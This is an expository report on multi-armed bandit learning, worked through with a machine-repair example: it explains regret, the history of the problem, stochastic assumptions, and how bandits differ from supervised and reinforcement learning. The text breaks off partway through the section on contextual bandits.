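# Multi-Armed Bandits: Learning Online from the Loss of the Chosen Action Alone

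## The bandit problem and its terms

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner (a person or a computer program) repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees only how that action turned out. It aims to do well over the whole run of choices, including the early ones, when it knows little about the actions. Statisticians first studied the problem with medical trials in mind. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) places the prominent modern uses on the web, where sites choose which advertisement, headline or page layout to show next.

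*Learning from Data Streams* (Read and Žliobaitė, 2022) describes a stream of malfunction alerts that all report the same new condition. For each alert, technicians try one of several treatments and see whether it worked. Chance affects the outcome, so a treatment that works on one machine can fail on the next. Suppose, for illustration, that there are three treatments, which fail with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The technicians do not know these probabilities. If they did, they would always use treatment 1, which fails on average one time in five.

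The technicians get no training instances, meaning past cases from which they could work out how every treatment would have done. They build up a list of (action, loss) pairs, such as (treatment 2, worked), (treatment 3, failed), (treatment 2, failed). Read and Žliobaitė treat this list as a stream of training data in its own right. It is unusual training data because the technicians' own choices determine what goes into it, and a treatment they never try does not appear. Read and Žliobaitė also see a strong case here for learning after every alert, because treatments can be expensive and losses costly.

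### The protocol

The game has K actions and lasts for T rounds. In each round t, from 1 to T:

1. The learner picks one action, A(t), on the basis of its past actions and their losses, and perhaps a coin toss.
2. That action produces a loss, L(t), between 0 and 1.
3. The learner sees L(t) and nothing else.

An action is also called an *arm*. A *round* is one choice and the loss that follows it, and the *horizon* T is the total number of rounds. In the repair example, each alert is a round, and T might be 1,000. The *loss* measures how badly the chosen action turned out, with 1 for a failed repair and 0 for a successful one. It can also fall between 0 and 1, for example if it is hours of downtime divided by the longest downtime possible.

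Each arm a has a distribution of losses that the learner does not know. The average of that distribution is the arm's *mean loss*, μ(a), which is the probability of failure when the loss is 1 for failure and 0 for success. The smallest mean loss among the arms is μ⋆. The *gap* of an arm, Δ(a) = μ(a) − μ⋆, is how much worse it is than the best arm on average. The three treatments have gaps of 0, 0.1 and 0.3.

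Much of the literature uses rewards instead of losses. Setting reward = 1 − loss turns the failure probabilities into success probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 and leaves the gaps unchanged. Seldin (2026) remarks in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* that the choice makes no difference for random losses of this kind.

Seldin describes the game as a table of losses with one row for each action and one column for each round. The table is filled in before play begins. In each round the learner picks a row and sees only the loss of that action in that round. This is *bandit feedback*. Under *full information* the learner would see the whole column after each round, as an investor sees the day's price of every stock, including those she did not buy. With three treatments and 1,000 alerts the table has 3,000 cells, and the learner never sees 2,000 of them.

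Because of the covered cells, the technicians must balance *exploration*, which means choosing an action in order to learn about it, against *exploitation*, which means choosing the action that looks best so far. Suppose they try each treatment once and then stick with one that worked. With probability 0.2 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.17, treatment 1 fails its only trial while at least one of the others succeeds. The technicians then settle on an inferior treatment, which causes on average at least one extra failure in every ten cases. They never discover the mistake, because they have stopped collecting data on treatment 1. If they instead split the machines evenly among the treatments forever, they get excellent estimates of all three failure probabilities, but they keep sending a third of the machines to treatment 3 long after it is clearly the worst.

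The name "multi-armed bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", old slang for a slot machine, which has one lever and takes the player's money. Accounts differ on whether a machine with several arms ever existed. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins, in a 1985 paper that Seldin quotes, wrote of "an imagined slot machine". Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, trace the name to a real machine. In the 1950s Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush studied how animals learn by running mice through a T-shaped maze with food at one end or the other. To put people in a similar position, they used a machine with two levers, each with its own random pay-off, and called it a two-armed bandit.

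### Regret

The number of failures alone is a poor measure of how well the technicians chose. A fault that resists every treatment will produce many failures whatever they do. The usual remedy is to compare the learner with someone who knew the best arm from the start and played it in every round. *Regret* is the learner's expected total loss minus the expected total loss of that better-informed player:

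R(T) = E[L(1) + L(2) + … + L(T)] − T μ⋆

Here E stands for the expected value, the average over the chance in the losses and over any coin tosses by the learner. (Seldin calls this quantity pseudo-regret, to keep it apart from versions that come up under *What regret measures*.)

A short calculation puts regret into a more useful form. Begin by sharing out the term T μ⋆ among the rounds, so that regret becomes a sum of expected excess losses, one per round:

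R(T) = Σₜ E[L(t) − μ⋆]

Now look at a single round. The learner chose A(t) from what it had seen before, and the new loss is a fresh draw from that arm's distribution. Once we know which arm it chose, the expected loss is therefore the arm's mean loss, μ(A(t)), and the expected excess is the arm's gap:

R(T) = Σₜ E[Δ(A(t))]

The last step is bookkeeping. Let N(a) be the number of rounds in which the learner plays arm a. Each of those rounds adds the same amount, Δ(a), so we can add up by arm instead of by round:

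R(T) = Σₐ Δ(a) E[N(a)]

Regret is the sum over arms of each arm's gap times its expected number of plays. The expectation is needed because N(a), the number of plays of arm a, depends on the losses the learner happens to see.

Take technicians who ignore everything they see and choose a treatment at random for each of 1,000 alerts.

| Treatment | Mean loss | Gap | Expected plays | Expected extra failures |
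|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 333.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 333.3 | 33.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 333.3 | 100 |
| All | | | 1,000 | 133.3 |

Their regret is about 133 failures. Counting failures directly gives the same result, since random choice fails on a third of the machines, or 333, and treatment 1 alone would have failed on 200. Over 10,000 alerts the regret would be about 1,333, because technicians who learn nothing have the same expected regret on every alert.

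The decomposition also reduces the design of a bandit algorithm to controlling how often it plays each inferior arm. Playing treatment 1 adds no regret. Playing treatment 3 one hundred times adds as much regret as playing treatment 2 three hundred times, which is 30 expected extra failures. Regret is used to analyse a method from outside. A learner, like the technicians, cannot calculate its own regret from its record because it does not know the gaps.

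### Thompson and Robbins

The bandit problem was studied before it had that name. Thompson (1933), in *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, worked out how to judge from two small samples which of two treatments is better. According to Lattimore and Szepesvári, he was thinking of how cruel it is for a medical trial to keep assigning patients blindly while one drug is visibly doing better. He defended "the use of data, however meagre, as a guide to action" when a decision cannot wait for more data.

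His follow-up, *On the Theory of Apportionment* (Thompson, 1935), studies a problem close in form to the repair example. There may be any number of treatments, each with an unknown probability of failure, and a rule explained in *Algorithms for random losses* assigns each new case to one of them based on the failures and successes so far. Thompson tested the rule by hand. He shook ball bearings, some of them dulled in copper sulphate, in a triangular cardboard box and used the order in which they lined up to choose the next treatment. In one test the worse treatment always failed and the better one failed half the time. In four runs of 40 trials each, the worse treatment received 5, 9, 7 and 5 cases, an average of 6.5. With a gap of 0.5 between the failure probabilities, that is a little over 3 extra failures per run, compared with 10 under strict alternation. The rule did learn to favor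 the better treatment in this test, though four runs are few and the gap was very wide.

Wartime statisticians had learned to use the observations from an experiment to decide when to stop it. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, wanted to use them to decide what to sample next as well. In his example, a player has two coins of unknown bias and n tosses, chooses which coin to toss each time, and earns a dollar for every head. Robbins measured a rule for choosing by the player's average "loss per toss" due to ignorance of the better coin, which is regret divided by the number of rounds.

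His baseline was a player who picks one coin at random and keeps it, or who alternates between the two. In the worst case, where one coin always lands heads and the other never does, she loses 50 cents per toss. He then considered a player who keeps the same coin after a head and switches after a tail. Over many tosses, the worst-case loss under this rule is about 17 cents per toss. The same rule helps the technicians a little. If they stay with a treatment while it works and move on to the next after a failure, treatment 1 lasts 5 cases on average, treatment 2 lasts 3.3 and treatment 3 lasts 2. That makes three failures in every 10.3 cases, or about 90 extra failures in 1,000 alerts, compared with 133 for random choice. Since the rule uses only the last outcome, the rate of extra failures never falls either.

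Robbins's main result was a rule whose average loss per toss shrinks to zero. The player tosses the coin with the better average so far, except on certain increasingly rare tosses, fixed in advance, when the player tosses a preassigned coin regardless of past results. Robbins showed that this works for any two populations with well-defined means. The total loss can keep growing even as the average goes to zero, and Robbins did not say how fast it grows. He also left open which rule has the smallest worst-case loss for a given number of tosses.

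Lattimore and Szepesvári credit Thompson with introducing the bandit problem. Lai and Siegmund (2018), in *Herbert Robbins*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, credit Robbins, who did not cite Thompson. Both claims have some merit. Thompson posed the allocation problem and gave a working rule nearly twenty years before Robbins, but Robbins set the goal of maximizing the expected total and measured rules by how far they fall short of that maximum, as the field still does.

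### What makes the problem stochastic

The derivation of regret above relied on every loss being a fresh draw from a fixed distribution. A problem with this property is called a *stochastic bandit*, and it rests on three assumptions.

One assumption is that the distributions are fixed, so each treatment has the same failure probability for the thousandth alert as for the first. This assumption would fail if the machines aged or a supplier changed a part without notice.

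Another assumption is that the draws are independent. Given a treatment's failure probability, its outcome on one machine doesn't help predict its outcome on the next. This assumption fails if, for example, ten machines in a row come from a defective batch that resists treatment 1. The ten failures would look like strong evidence against the treatment, but they would be little more evidence than one failure. *Losses that follow no fixed distribution* covers problems without fixed distributions or independence, up to the *adversarial bandit*, where the losses may be any sequence.

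The remaining assumption is that today's choice does not affect later losses. In Seldin's medical example, this holds from one patient to the next but fails for successive treatments of the same patient, because each treatment changes his condition. For machine repairs, the assumption is reasonable if every alert concerns a different machine, but it fails if a botched repair weakens a machine that will soon need repair again. It also fails if technicians get better at a type of repair with practice. In such cases the learner has to plan ahead, and the problem is no longer a bandit problem (see *How bandits differ from reinforcement learning*).

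The example also simplifies what the learner sees in two ways. First, all the alerts report the same fault, so the technicians can use only their record to choose a treatment. If they knew each machine's age or model before choosing, they would have a *context*, which the section on reinforcement learning also covers. Second, they always learn promptly whether the repair worked, but only for the treatment they chose. *Feedback that shows more or less than the chosen loss* changes that part of the protocol.

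## How bandits differ from supervised learning

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that come with their correct answers. A program that sorts photographs learns from photographs that people have already labelled "cat" or "dog". A bandit learner sees only the loss of the action it chose, not which action was correct, so a rule that works well in supervised learning can fail badly in a bandit problem.

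### The loss as a function of the case

The loss of action a is ℓ(a, Z), where Z is the training instance for the round and determines the loss each action would incur. In photo sorting, Z is a pair (X, Y) of a photograph X and its correct label Y. An action is a guess at the label, and its loss is 1 if the guess differs from Y and 0 if it matches.

A supervised learner receives the whole pair (X, Y), so it can compute the loss of every possible guess. It can also compute the loss ℓ(h(X), Y) of every *hypothesis* h, meaning every candidate rule for turning a photograph into a label. One labelled photograph is therefore enough to test many rules, including ones the learner has never used.

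In the repair example, Z is the complete condition of the machine. On one machine the losses of the three treatments might be 1, 0 and 0, so that treatment 1 would fail and either of the others would work. If the technicians choose treatment 1, they see its loss of 1. They never see Z, so they cannot compute the other two losses.

Supervised learners can work in rounds, as bandit learners do, so timing does not distinguish the two problems. Read and Žliobaitė describe supervised learners that predict as cases come in and receive the correct answers at least one step later. For example, a program that forecasts tomorrow's rain makes a guess every day. A day later, it learns whether it rained and can score every forecasting rule it might have used.

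In supervised learning, the learner receives the correct answer. This is *instructive* feedback, which shows what the learner should have done and is the same whatever it did. A bandit learner receives only the loss of its chosen action. This is *evaluative* feedback, which measures how well that action went. When a treatment fails, the technicians do not know whether another would have worked. When it succeeds, they know that no other treatment could have done better on that machine, since 0 is the lowest possible loss, but not whether the others would have done equally well.

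Instructive feedback is expensive because someone has to supply Y. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, gives the example of ImageNet, a collection of about 15 million images in 22,000 categories. Labelling it took 48,940 online workers in 167 countries more than two years. A bandit learner needs no labellers, but it incurs losses while collecting its data. In the repair example, even paid labellers could not supply the labels, because nobody can tell for certain from a repaired machine whether a different treatment would have worked.

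### Potential outcomes

Causal inference researchers call the numbers ℓ(1, Z), ℓ(2, Z) and ℓ(3, Z) the *potential outcomes* of a case. A doctor who gives a patient one drug sees only that drug's outcome. The effect of one drug compared with another on this patient is the difference between two potential outcomes, and nobody can observe both. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and a bandit learner faces it in every round.

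The technicians therefore cannot answer some questions, however many machines they treat. Suppose treatment 1 fails on 20% of machines and treatment 2 on 30%. Treatment 2 might fail on every machine where treatment 1 does, plus another 10% of all machines, or the two might never fail on the same machine. Because the technicians try only one treatment on each machine, they would collect the same kind of record in both cases. So when treatment 2 fails, they cannot tell how likely it is that treatment 1 would have worked on that machine. The probability is one third in the first case and 1 in the second.

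Regret depends only on the mean losses, and those the technicians can learn, provided that their choice of treatment has nothing to do with the condition of the machine. Suppose that half the machines are lightly worn and half badly worn, with these failure rates:

| | Lightly worn | Badly worn | All machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Treatment 2 | 20% | 40% | 30% |

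Treatment 1 is better on both kinds of machine. Suppose a foreman who can see the wear gives treatment 1 to every badly worn machine and treatment 2 to the rest. In his log, treatment 1 fails 30% of the time and treatment 2 fails 20%. A program trained on the log would predict failures accurately as long as the foreman kept assigning treatments this way. But anyone who used it to choose treatments would put every machine on treatment 2, and the overall failure rate would rise from 25% to 30%.

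Seldin makes the same point with boxers, who rarely wear glasses. Knowing that someone boxes helps predict good eyesight, but taking up boxing doesn't improve it. Supervised learning assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, and an intervention breaks that assumption. A bandit learner intervenes from the start. In the stochastic bandit, its choice is independent of the condition of the next machine, so each loss it sees is a fair draw from the chosen arm's distribution. (Averages of these draws can still mislead; see *When low average regret is not enough*.) Seldin adds that causal inference tries to understand how the world works, whereas a bandit learner only tries to find the actions that lead to good outcomes.

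### The four games

Seldin sorts the basic problems by how the losses in the table are generated and by what the learner observes. The losses can be drawn at random, with a fixed mean for each row, or set arbitrarily, and the learner gets either full information or bandit feedback, which makes four games.

| | Learner sees every action's loss | Learner sees only the chosen action's loss |
|---|---|---|
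| **Random losses with fixed means** | Prediction with expert advice, random version | Stochastic bandit |
| **Arbitrary losses** | Prediction with expert advice | Adversarial bandit |

The name "prediction with expert advice" comes from a story in which K experts each make a recommendation in every round. The learner follows one of them and afterwards sees how well all of them did. Seldin's example of random losses is the weather, which is uncertain but not adversarial. His example of arbitrary losses is spam filtering, where spammers keep changing their messages to get past the filter. In games with arbitrary losses, the opponent fixes all the losses before play begins, so it cannot respond to the learner's moves.

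Supervised learning fits into the upper left game if each hypothesis counts as an action. The rows of the table are then hypotheses, the columns are training instances, and the learner can fill in every cell. Unlike in the game as Seldin defines it, the learner usually studies the whole table before it has to act, and there may be infinitely many hypotheses. This report is mainly about the stochastic bandit, the next game to the right. The losses are random in the same way in both games, so any difference between the best results for the two must come from the feedback.

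### The greedy trap

The simplest way to use data is to pick whatever has worked best so far. In a game with full information, this rule is called *follow the leader*, and in each round it plays the action with the lowest average loss to date. A supervised learner does much the same when it selects the hypothesis with the fewest errors on its training data. Degenne, Garcelon and Perchet (2018) state in *Bandits with Side Observations* that, with random losses, the rule's regret stays below a fixed limit under full information however long the game lasts, but grows in proportion to T under bandit feedback. The repair example shows why.

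Suppose the technicians get bandit feedback and start by trying each treatment once. With probability 0.17, as before, treatment 1 fails its only trial while another treatment works. Treatment 1 then has an average loss of 1, while the average loss of the treatment that worked always stays below 1, so the rule never returns to treatment 1.

The 0.17 splits into three cases:

- Only treatment 2 works on its first trial, with probability 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.07. The technicians use it forever, at 0.1 extra failures per alert.
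- Treatments 2 and 3 both work, also with probability 0.07. The technicians use one or the other forever, at 0.1 or more extra failures per alert.
- Only treatment 3 works, with probability 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03. They use the worst treatment forever, at 0.3 extra failures per alert.

The expected number of extra failures per alert is at least 0.07 × 0.1 + 0.07 × 0.1 + 0.03 × 0.3 = 0.023, which comes to at least 23 over 1,000 alerts, 230 over 10,000 and 2,300 over 100,000. The true number is higher because treatment 1 can also work at first and soon fall permanently behind.

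If the technicians could see, after each alert, what all three treatments would have done, the same bad luck could still occur in the first round, but it would do little harm. They would keep collecting data about treatment 1 while using another treatment, and its average loss would soon drop to near its true value.

A short calculation turns this into a bound. Let a⋆ be the best arm and take any inferior arm a. In each past round, look at the difference ℓ(a, Z) − ℓ(a⋆, Z). It lies between −1 and 1, its mean is the gap Δ(a), and it is independent from one round to the next. After n rounds, follow the leader can pick arm a only if the average of these n differences is zero or less, although their mean is Δ(a). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent bounded numbers strays from its mean, gives

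P(arm a leads after n rounds) ≤ exp(−n Δ(a)²/2)

The probability shrinks by a constant factor with every round, so the sum over all rounds is finite. It is a geometric series:

Σₙ exp(−n Δ(a)²/2) = 1 / (exp(Δ(a)²/2) − 1) ≤ 2/Δ(a)²

The last step uses the fact that eˣ − 1 is at least x. Arm a therefore gets at most 2/Δ(a)² expected plays after the first round, at any horizon. Each play adds Δ(a) to the regret, so

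R(T) ≤ Σₐ 2/Δ(a) + the regret of the first round

where the sum runs over the inferior arms. For the three treatments the sum is 2/0.1 + 2/0.3, or about 26.7. The first round, which the technicians play without data, adds at most 0.3. The regret is thus at most 27 after 1,000 alerts and still at most 27 after a million.

The bound is loose. If the three treatments' outcomes on a machine are independent, the expected regret is between 2 and 3 extra failures in total, by a normal approximation. The technicians can use the rule without knowing the gaps, which appear only in the analysis.

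A bandit learner sees one loss per round instead of K, and it has to play an arm to see that arm's loss. One of Seldin's exercises separates these two handicaps. Suppose the technicians treat each machine with the current leader but, instead of learning how that repair went, they see the result of a single treatment of their choice on a test bench. They test the three treatments in rotation. Each treatment then gains one observation every three alerts, and the calculation still works with slightly different constants. Hoeffding's inequality for two separate samples bounds the probability that treatment a leads after n rotations by exp(−n Δ(a)²). Each rotation lasts three rounds, so the regret is at most 3 × (1/0.1 + 1/0.3) = 40, plus less than 1 for the first rotation.

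A learner that sees only one loss per round can thus keep its regret bounded, but not if that loss must be the loss of the action it played. Degenne and colleagues proved the stronger result that a learner with ordinary bandit feedback can keep its regret bounded if it gets a free extra observation from time to time, however rarely. Without free observations, the regret of the best bandit algorithms grows with the logarithm of T (see *The least regret any algorithm can achieve*).

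### What one loss per round costs in the worst case

The bound 2/Δ(a) grows as the gap shrinks, because similar arms take longer to tell apart. When the gap is very small, the bound is no use. With a gap of 0.001 the bound is 2,000, but a learner who picked the worse of two such arms in every one of 1,000 rounds would have a regret of only 1. The worst problem for a given horizon has the largest gap that is still too small to detect in time.

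Suppose there are K arms, and all but the best have an expected loss Δ higher than the best arm's. Under full information, the learner sees the loss of every arm in every round. After n rounds, each inferior arm has a lower total loss than the best arm with probability at most exp(−nΔ²/2), so it takes roughly (log K)/Δ² rounds before the best arm is likely to have the lowest total loss. Until then, the learner's regret may grow by Δ per round, reaching about (log K)/Δ. The regret also can't exceed ΔT over T rounds. These two bounds are equal when Δ is about √((log K)/T), which gives a regret of order √(T log K).

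Under bandit feedback, the learner sees the loss of only one arm per round. To detect a gap of Δ, it needs about 1/Δ² losses from each arm, which takes about K/Δ² rounds, and the regret over that time can reach about K/Δ. Regret also can't exceed ΔT. The two bounds are equal when Δ = √(K/T), where the regret is of order √(KT). This argument is a sketch, but both rates are correct. Some algorithms achieve them, and none can do better by more than a constant factor. The proof for bandits is in *The least regret any algorithm can achieve*.

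| Arms K | Rounds T | √(T log K), full information | √(KT), bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 33 | 55 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 68 | 316 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 679 | 3,162 |

The table leaves out constants, so only the comparison between the two kinds of feedback is meaningful. With three arms, bandit feedback adds only a little regret. With 100 arms, the regret is almost five times as large as with full information. The difference in waiting time is even larger, since a learner with full information needs about 46,000 rounds to bring its average regret per round down to 0.01, while a bandit learner needs about a million.

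Degenne and colleagues give the same two rates for arbitrary losses. Seldin's textbook has a pair of closely related algorithms for that setting, with regret of at most √(2T ln K) when the learner sees everything and √(2KT ln K) when it sees one loss, so the price of the missing entries is a factor of exactly √K. (A different algorithm, also covered in *Losses that follow no fixed distribution*, removes the logarithm from the bandit rate.)

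*Fundamental Limits of Online and Distributed Algorithms for Statistical Learning and Estimation* (Shamir, 2013) examines whether a learner could do better by observing something other than the loss of its chosen action, if that observation contained equally little information. In the paper's hide-and-seek problem, d coins are tossed in every round. All are fair except one, which lands heads with probability ½ + ρ, and the learner has to find it. A learner that sees every coin needs on the order of (log d)/ρ² rounds. If it can keep only b bits of information from each round, it needs on the order of (d/b)/ρ², whichever bits it chooses. For a given ρ, doubling the number of coins therefore adds a fixed number of rounds when the learner sees everything, but doubles the number of rounds when it keeps only b bits.

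The result holds for any b bits, even if the learner can choose different bits to keep in each round. It could record one coin exactly or a summary of all of them, but a summary of many coins contains very little about each, and an exact record of one coin is probably about the wrong coin. For online learning, Shamir derived a worst-case regret of at least order √((K/b)T), which is the bandit rate when the learner keeps one bit per round. So even if the technicians could replace "did this repair work?" with a cleverer yes-or-no question about the machine, they could not in general avoid the factor K.

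More feedback reduces regret even when it is incomplete. Zhao and Chen (2019), in *Stochastic One-Sided Full-Information Bandit*, studied a learner who sees the loss of the chosen arm and of every higher-numbered arm. They found an algorithm with regret of order √(T log(TK)), close to the rate for full information.

### Classification with right-or-wrong feedback

One case falls awkwardly between the two kinds of feedback. Suppose a program forwards each fault report to one of 50 departments. Supervised training would give it the correct department for each report, but here it learns only whether the department it picked was correct.

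Suppose a program must pick the correct one of 50 departments and is told only whether its pick was right. If the pick was right, the program knows the correct answer and therefore the loss of all 50 choices. If the pick was wrong, the program has ruled out one department and 49 remain. With only two departments, a wrong pick identifies the right one, so being told "right" or "wrong" is as good as seeing the label. The disadvantage of not seeing the label therefore depends on the number of labels, K.

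The effect of seeing only the chosen action's loss is easiest to measure when one of the program's candidate rules is perfect. In an example with N = 1,000 rules, the program assigns each report to the department that gets the most votes from rules with no known mistakes.

- If it then sees the correct department, each mistake eliminates at least half of the surviving rules. The correct department cannot have had more votes than the winner, so at most half of the rules voted for it. The number of mistakes is at most log₂ N, which here means 9.
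- If it hears only "wrong", it can eliminate only the rules that voted for its pick. The winner of a vote among K options has at least 1/K of the votes, so each mistake eliminates at least one fiftieth of the rules. The number of mistakes is at most about K ln N, or 341 by the exact calculation.

A factor of this size is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose there are ten kinds of report and each kind may belong to any of the 50 departments. If the program is told the correct department after each guess, it makes at most one mistake per kind, or ten in all. If it is told only whether its guess was right, it may have to try 49 wrong departments for each kind, or 490 in all.

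When no rule is perfect, regret against the best rule is the natural measure. Treating each of the 1,000 rules as an arm gives no guarantee, because Seldin's bandit bound for 10,000 reports is then √(2 × 1,000 × 10,000 × ln 1,000), or about 11,750 extra mistakes, which is more than the number of reports. But the program knows what each rule would have picked, so one outcome is evidence about every rule that agreed with the choice. Seldin presents an algorithm that uses this and has regret of at most √(2KT ln N), where K is the number of departments, T the number of reports and N the number of rules. In the example, this is about 2,630. If the program were shown the correct labels, the bound would be √(2T ln N), or about 370.

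These two bounds differ by a factor of √K, about 7 for 50 departments. This is an upper limit on how much worse the learner does when it sees only the loss of its chosen action, since Seldin's algorithm works for losses of any pattern, whereas in classification exactly one label is right. With two departments, √K is 1.4, but the learner does no worse because the loss of one choice reveals the loss of the other.

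The missing labels are also the ones that would help the program most. Once it is right on 90% of reports, it has the correct labels for those. For the 10% it still gets wrong, the feedback rules out only one department.

### Generalization error and regret

In the classical setting, a supervised learner receives n instances drawn from one distribution, selects a hypothesis, and then uses it. The usual measure of success is the *generalization error*, the expected loss of the selected hypothesis on a new instance. Seldin's basic guarantee for a choice among M hypotheses is that the probability that any of them has an expected loss at least ε above its average loss on the sample is at most M exp(−2nε²). The factor M comes from selection, which Seldin compares to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. Among many poor archers, one will probably hit the bull's-eye by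 luck. Because n is in the exponent, a modest amount of extra data makes up for a large M.

This guarantee does not count mistakes on the training sample. If the technicians use each treatment on 300 machines and then choose the one with the fewest failures, Hoeffding's inequality shows that they choose an inferior treatment with probability at most about 5%, and in nearly all those cases it is treatment 2. The expected loss of their choice is then within about 0.005 of the best possible, which is an excellent result by the standard of generalization error. Regret also includes losses during the trials, where the inferior treatments cause an expected 300 × 0.1 + 300 × 0.3 = 120 more failures than the best treatment would have. These failures matter because each one leaves a machine broken, whereas a wrong guess about a stored photograph harms nobody.

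The guarantee also assumes that the learner's choices had no influence on the sample, which is never true of a bandit learner's record. In the trial above, each treatment has exactly 300 results, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. A learner that adapts as it goes stops playing an arm after a run of bad results, so the number of results depends on the results themselves. The inequality is valid for a number of draws fixed in advance, so, as Seldin points out, it does not apply directly here. His remedy is to require the estimate to be accurate for every possible number of draws at once and to add up the probabilities of error, which widens the margin of uncertainty around each average.

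However, a learner can choose its own data and still see more than the loss of its chosen action. In *active learning*, which Zhu also studied, the learner decides which photographs people should label and then receives instructive feedback, the full correct answer for each. It can learn accurate rules from far fewer labels than it would need if it took photographs as they came.

Zhu compared the two settings on *model selection*, the task of deciding how large a set of options to consider when the problem's complexity is unknown. A supervised learner can score the best rule from a small set and the best rule from a large set on the same held-out instances, and the penalty is only logarithmic. Zhu proved that the penalty is polynomial for a bandit learner that has to keep regret low. This learner cannot score the larger set without playing actions from it, and those plays add to its regret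 if the smaller set would have been enough. When the learner only had to name the best action at the end, and the losses along the way did not count, Zhu found that the penalty was modest.

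## How bandits differ from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the learner's actions change what it faces later, which cannot happen in a stochastic bandit. A driver who takes a wrong turn, for instance, meets different roads from then on. Like a bandit learner, a reinforcement learner has to estimate how good its actions are, but it also has to plan ahead.

### Markov decision processes

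The standard model of this situation is the *Markov decision process*, which has four parts:

- a set of S *states*, the situations in which the learner can find itself;
- a set of K actions;
- *transition probabilities* P(s′ | s, a), the chance that the next state is s′ if the learner takes action a in state s;
- a mean loss μ(s, a) for each action in each state.

At each step the learner sees the current state, picks an action, incurs a loss and moves to the next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

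*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to score a policy. The score can be the policy's expected total loss over a fixed number of steps H, or its long-run average loss per step. It can also be the sum of all future losses, with the loss t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1, so that distant losses count for less.

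If there is only one state, every action leads back to it. The transitions then no longer matter, μ(s, a) becomes μ(a), and the problem is a stochastic bandit.

For Seldin, online learning is mainly about estimation under uncertainty, while reinforcement learning combines estimation with planning. If the technicians knew the three failure probabilities, they would only have to choose the option with the smallest one. Seldin contrasts this with a mouse trying to reach a safe slice of pizza, which has to plan a sequence of moves even if it knows exactly what each move does. If the floor is slippery, the mouse also has to learn where its moves lead.

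### A cheap patch

Suppose the technicians now service the same machine every week. The machine is either sound or faulty, and they can patch it or overhaul it.

| State | Action | Loss | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Patch | 0.1 | Faulty |
| Sound | Overhaul | 0.3 | Sound |
| Faulty | Either | 1 | Sound |

Technicians who mistake this for a bandit problem might start with a sound machine and alternate the two actions. They then always patch a sound machine, for a loss of 0.1, and always overhaul the faulty machine that the patch left behind, for a loss of 1. After a few rounds they settle on the patch. From then on their losses alternate between 0.1 and 1, an average of 0.55 per week, whereas overhauling every week would have meant a loss of 0.3 per week.

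More data does not correct the mistake. The patch's recorded average loss rises towards 0.55, but the overhaul's stays at 1. Choosing at random does not help either, although it would have protected the technicians from the foreman's misleading log in the previous section. If they toss a coin every week, the machine is sound two thirds of the time, and the average loss is 0.4 for the patch and 0.53 for the overhaul. The patch has the lower average in every trial of this kind because its loss is lower on a sound machine and the same on a faulty one. The breakdown it causes comes a week later and is recorded under whichever action the coin picks then.

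Regret can also fail to reveal the problem. If the learner always patches, regret compares its losses with those of overhauling in the same weeks, with the machine in the state that patching left it. The overhaul losses alternate between 0.3 and 1, averaging 0.65, so patching seems to have been the better choice. *Policy regret*, covered in *Losses that follow no fixed distribution*, instead compares the learner's loss with the loss it would have incurred if it had overhauled every week.

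Technicians who know the table can find the right policy by working backwards. Let Vₙ be the lowest total loss they can achieve with n weeks to go. In a faulty week they pay 1 and continue from a sound machine. In a sound week they compare the two actions, adding to each one's immediate loss the lowest total from the state it leads to:

| Weeks left | Patch now | Overhaul now | Vₙ if sound | Vₙ if faulty |
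|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 + 1.1 = 1.2 | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.1 + 1.4 = 1.5 | 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

They should overhaul a sound machine every week except the last, when a fault would come too late to matter. This method is called *dynamic programming*, and each step from one row to the next applies the Bellman equation.

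With a discount factor γ, the better action depends on how much the technicians care about next week. A patch followed by a breakdown has a discounted loss of 0.1 + γ, and two overhauls have a discounted loss of 0.3 + 0.3γ. The machine is sound after either sequence, so the overhaul is better whenever γ is above 2/7.

### Contextual bandits

Knowing the state of the machine would not be enough to correct the technicians' mistake. Suppose they inspect it before every service and keep separate records for sound and faulty machines. For a sound machine, the recorded loss is 0.1 for the patch and 0.3 for the overhaul, so they patch, and their loss is still 0.55 per week. They have all the information they need, but they ignore how their action affects the machine's later state.

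In a *contextual bandit*, the learner sees a context before each choice, such as a machine's model or age, and the loss depends on both the context and the action. The choice does not affect the next context, so the learner needs only a separate record for each context. Contextual bandits lie between plain bandits, which have no states, and decision processes, in which actions change the state. Slivkins places them on a different scale, between random and adversarial losses, because the distribution of losses can change from round to round, but only with the context.

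With only a few contexts, the learner can run a separate bandit algorithm for each. If there are S contexts and context s comes up in T(s) rounds, the worst-case regret is of order √(K T(1)) + … + √(K T(S)), which is at most √(SKT). With three treatments and 1,000 alerts, going from one machine model to 20 raises √(SKT) from 55 to 245. The regret is larger, but it is now measured against a higher standard, the best treatment for each model.

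This approach fails when contexts rarely repeat, for example when the context is the machine's exact age. The learner then needs an assumption that connects one context to another. In the *linear model*, each arm a in round t comes with a list of d known numbers, its feature vector xₜ(a), and its mean loss is

μₜ(a) = xₜ(a)ᵀθ

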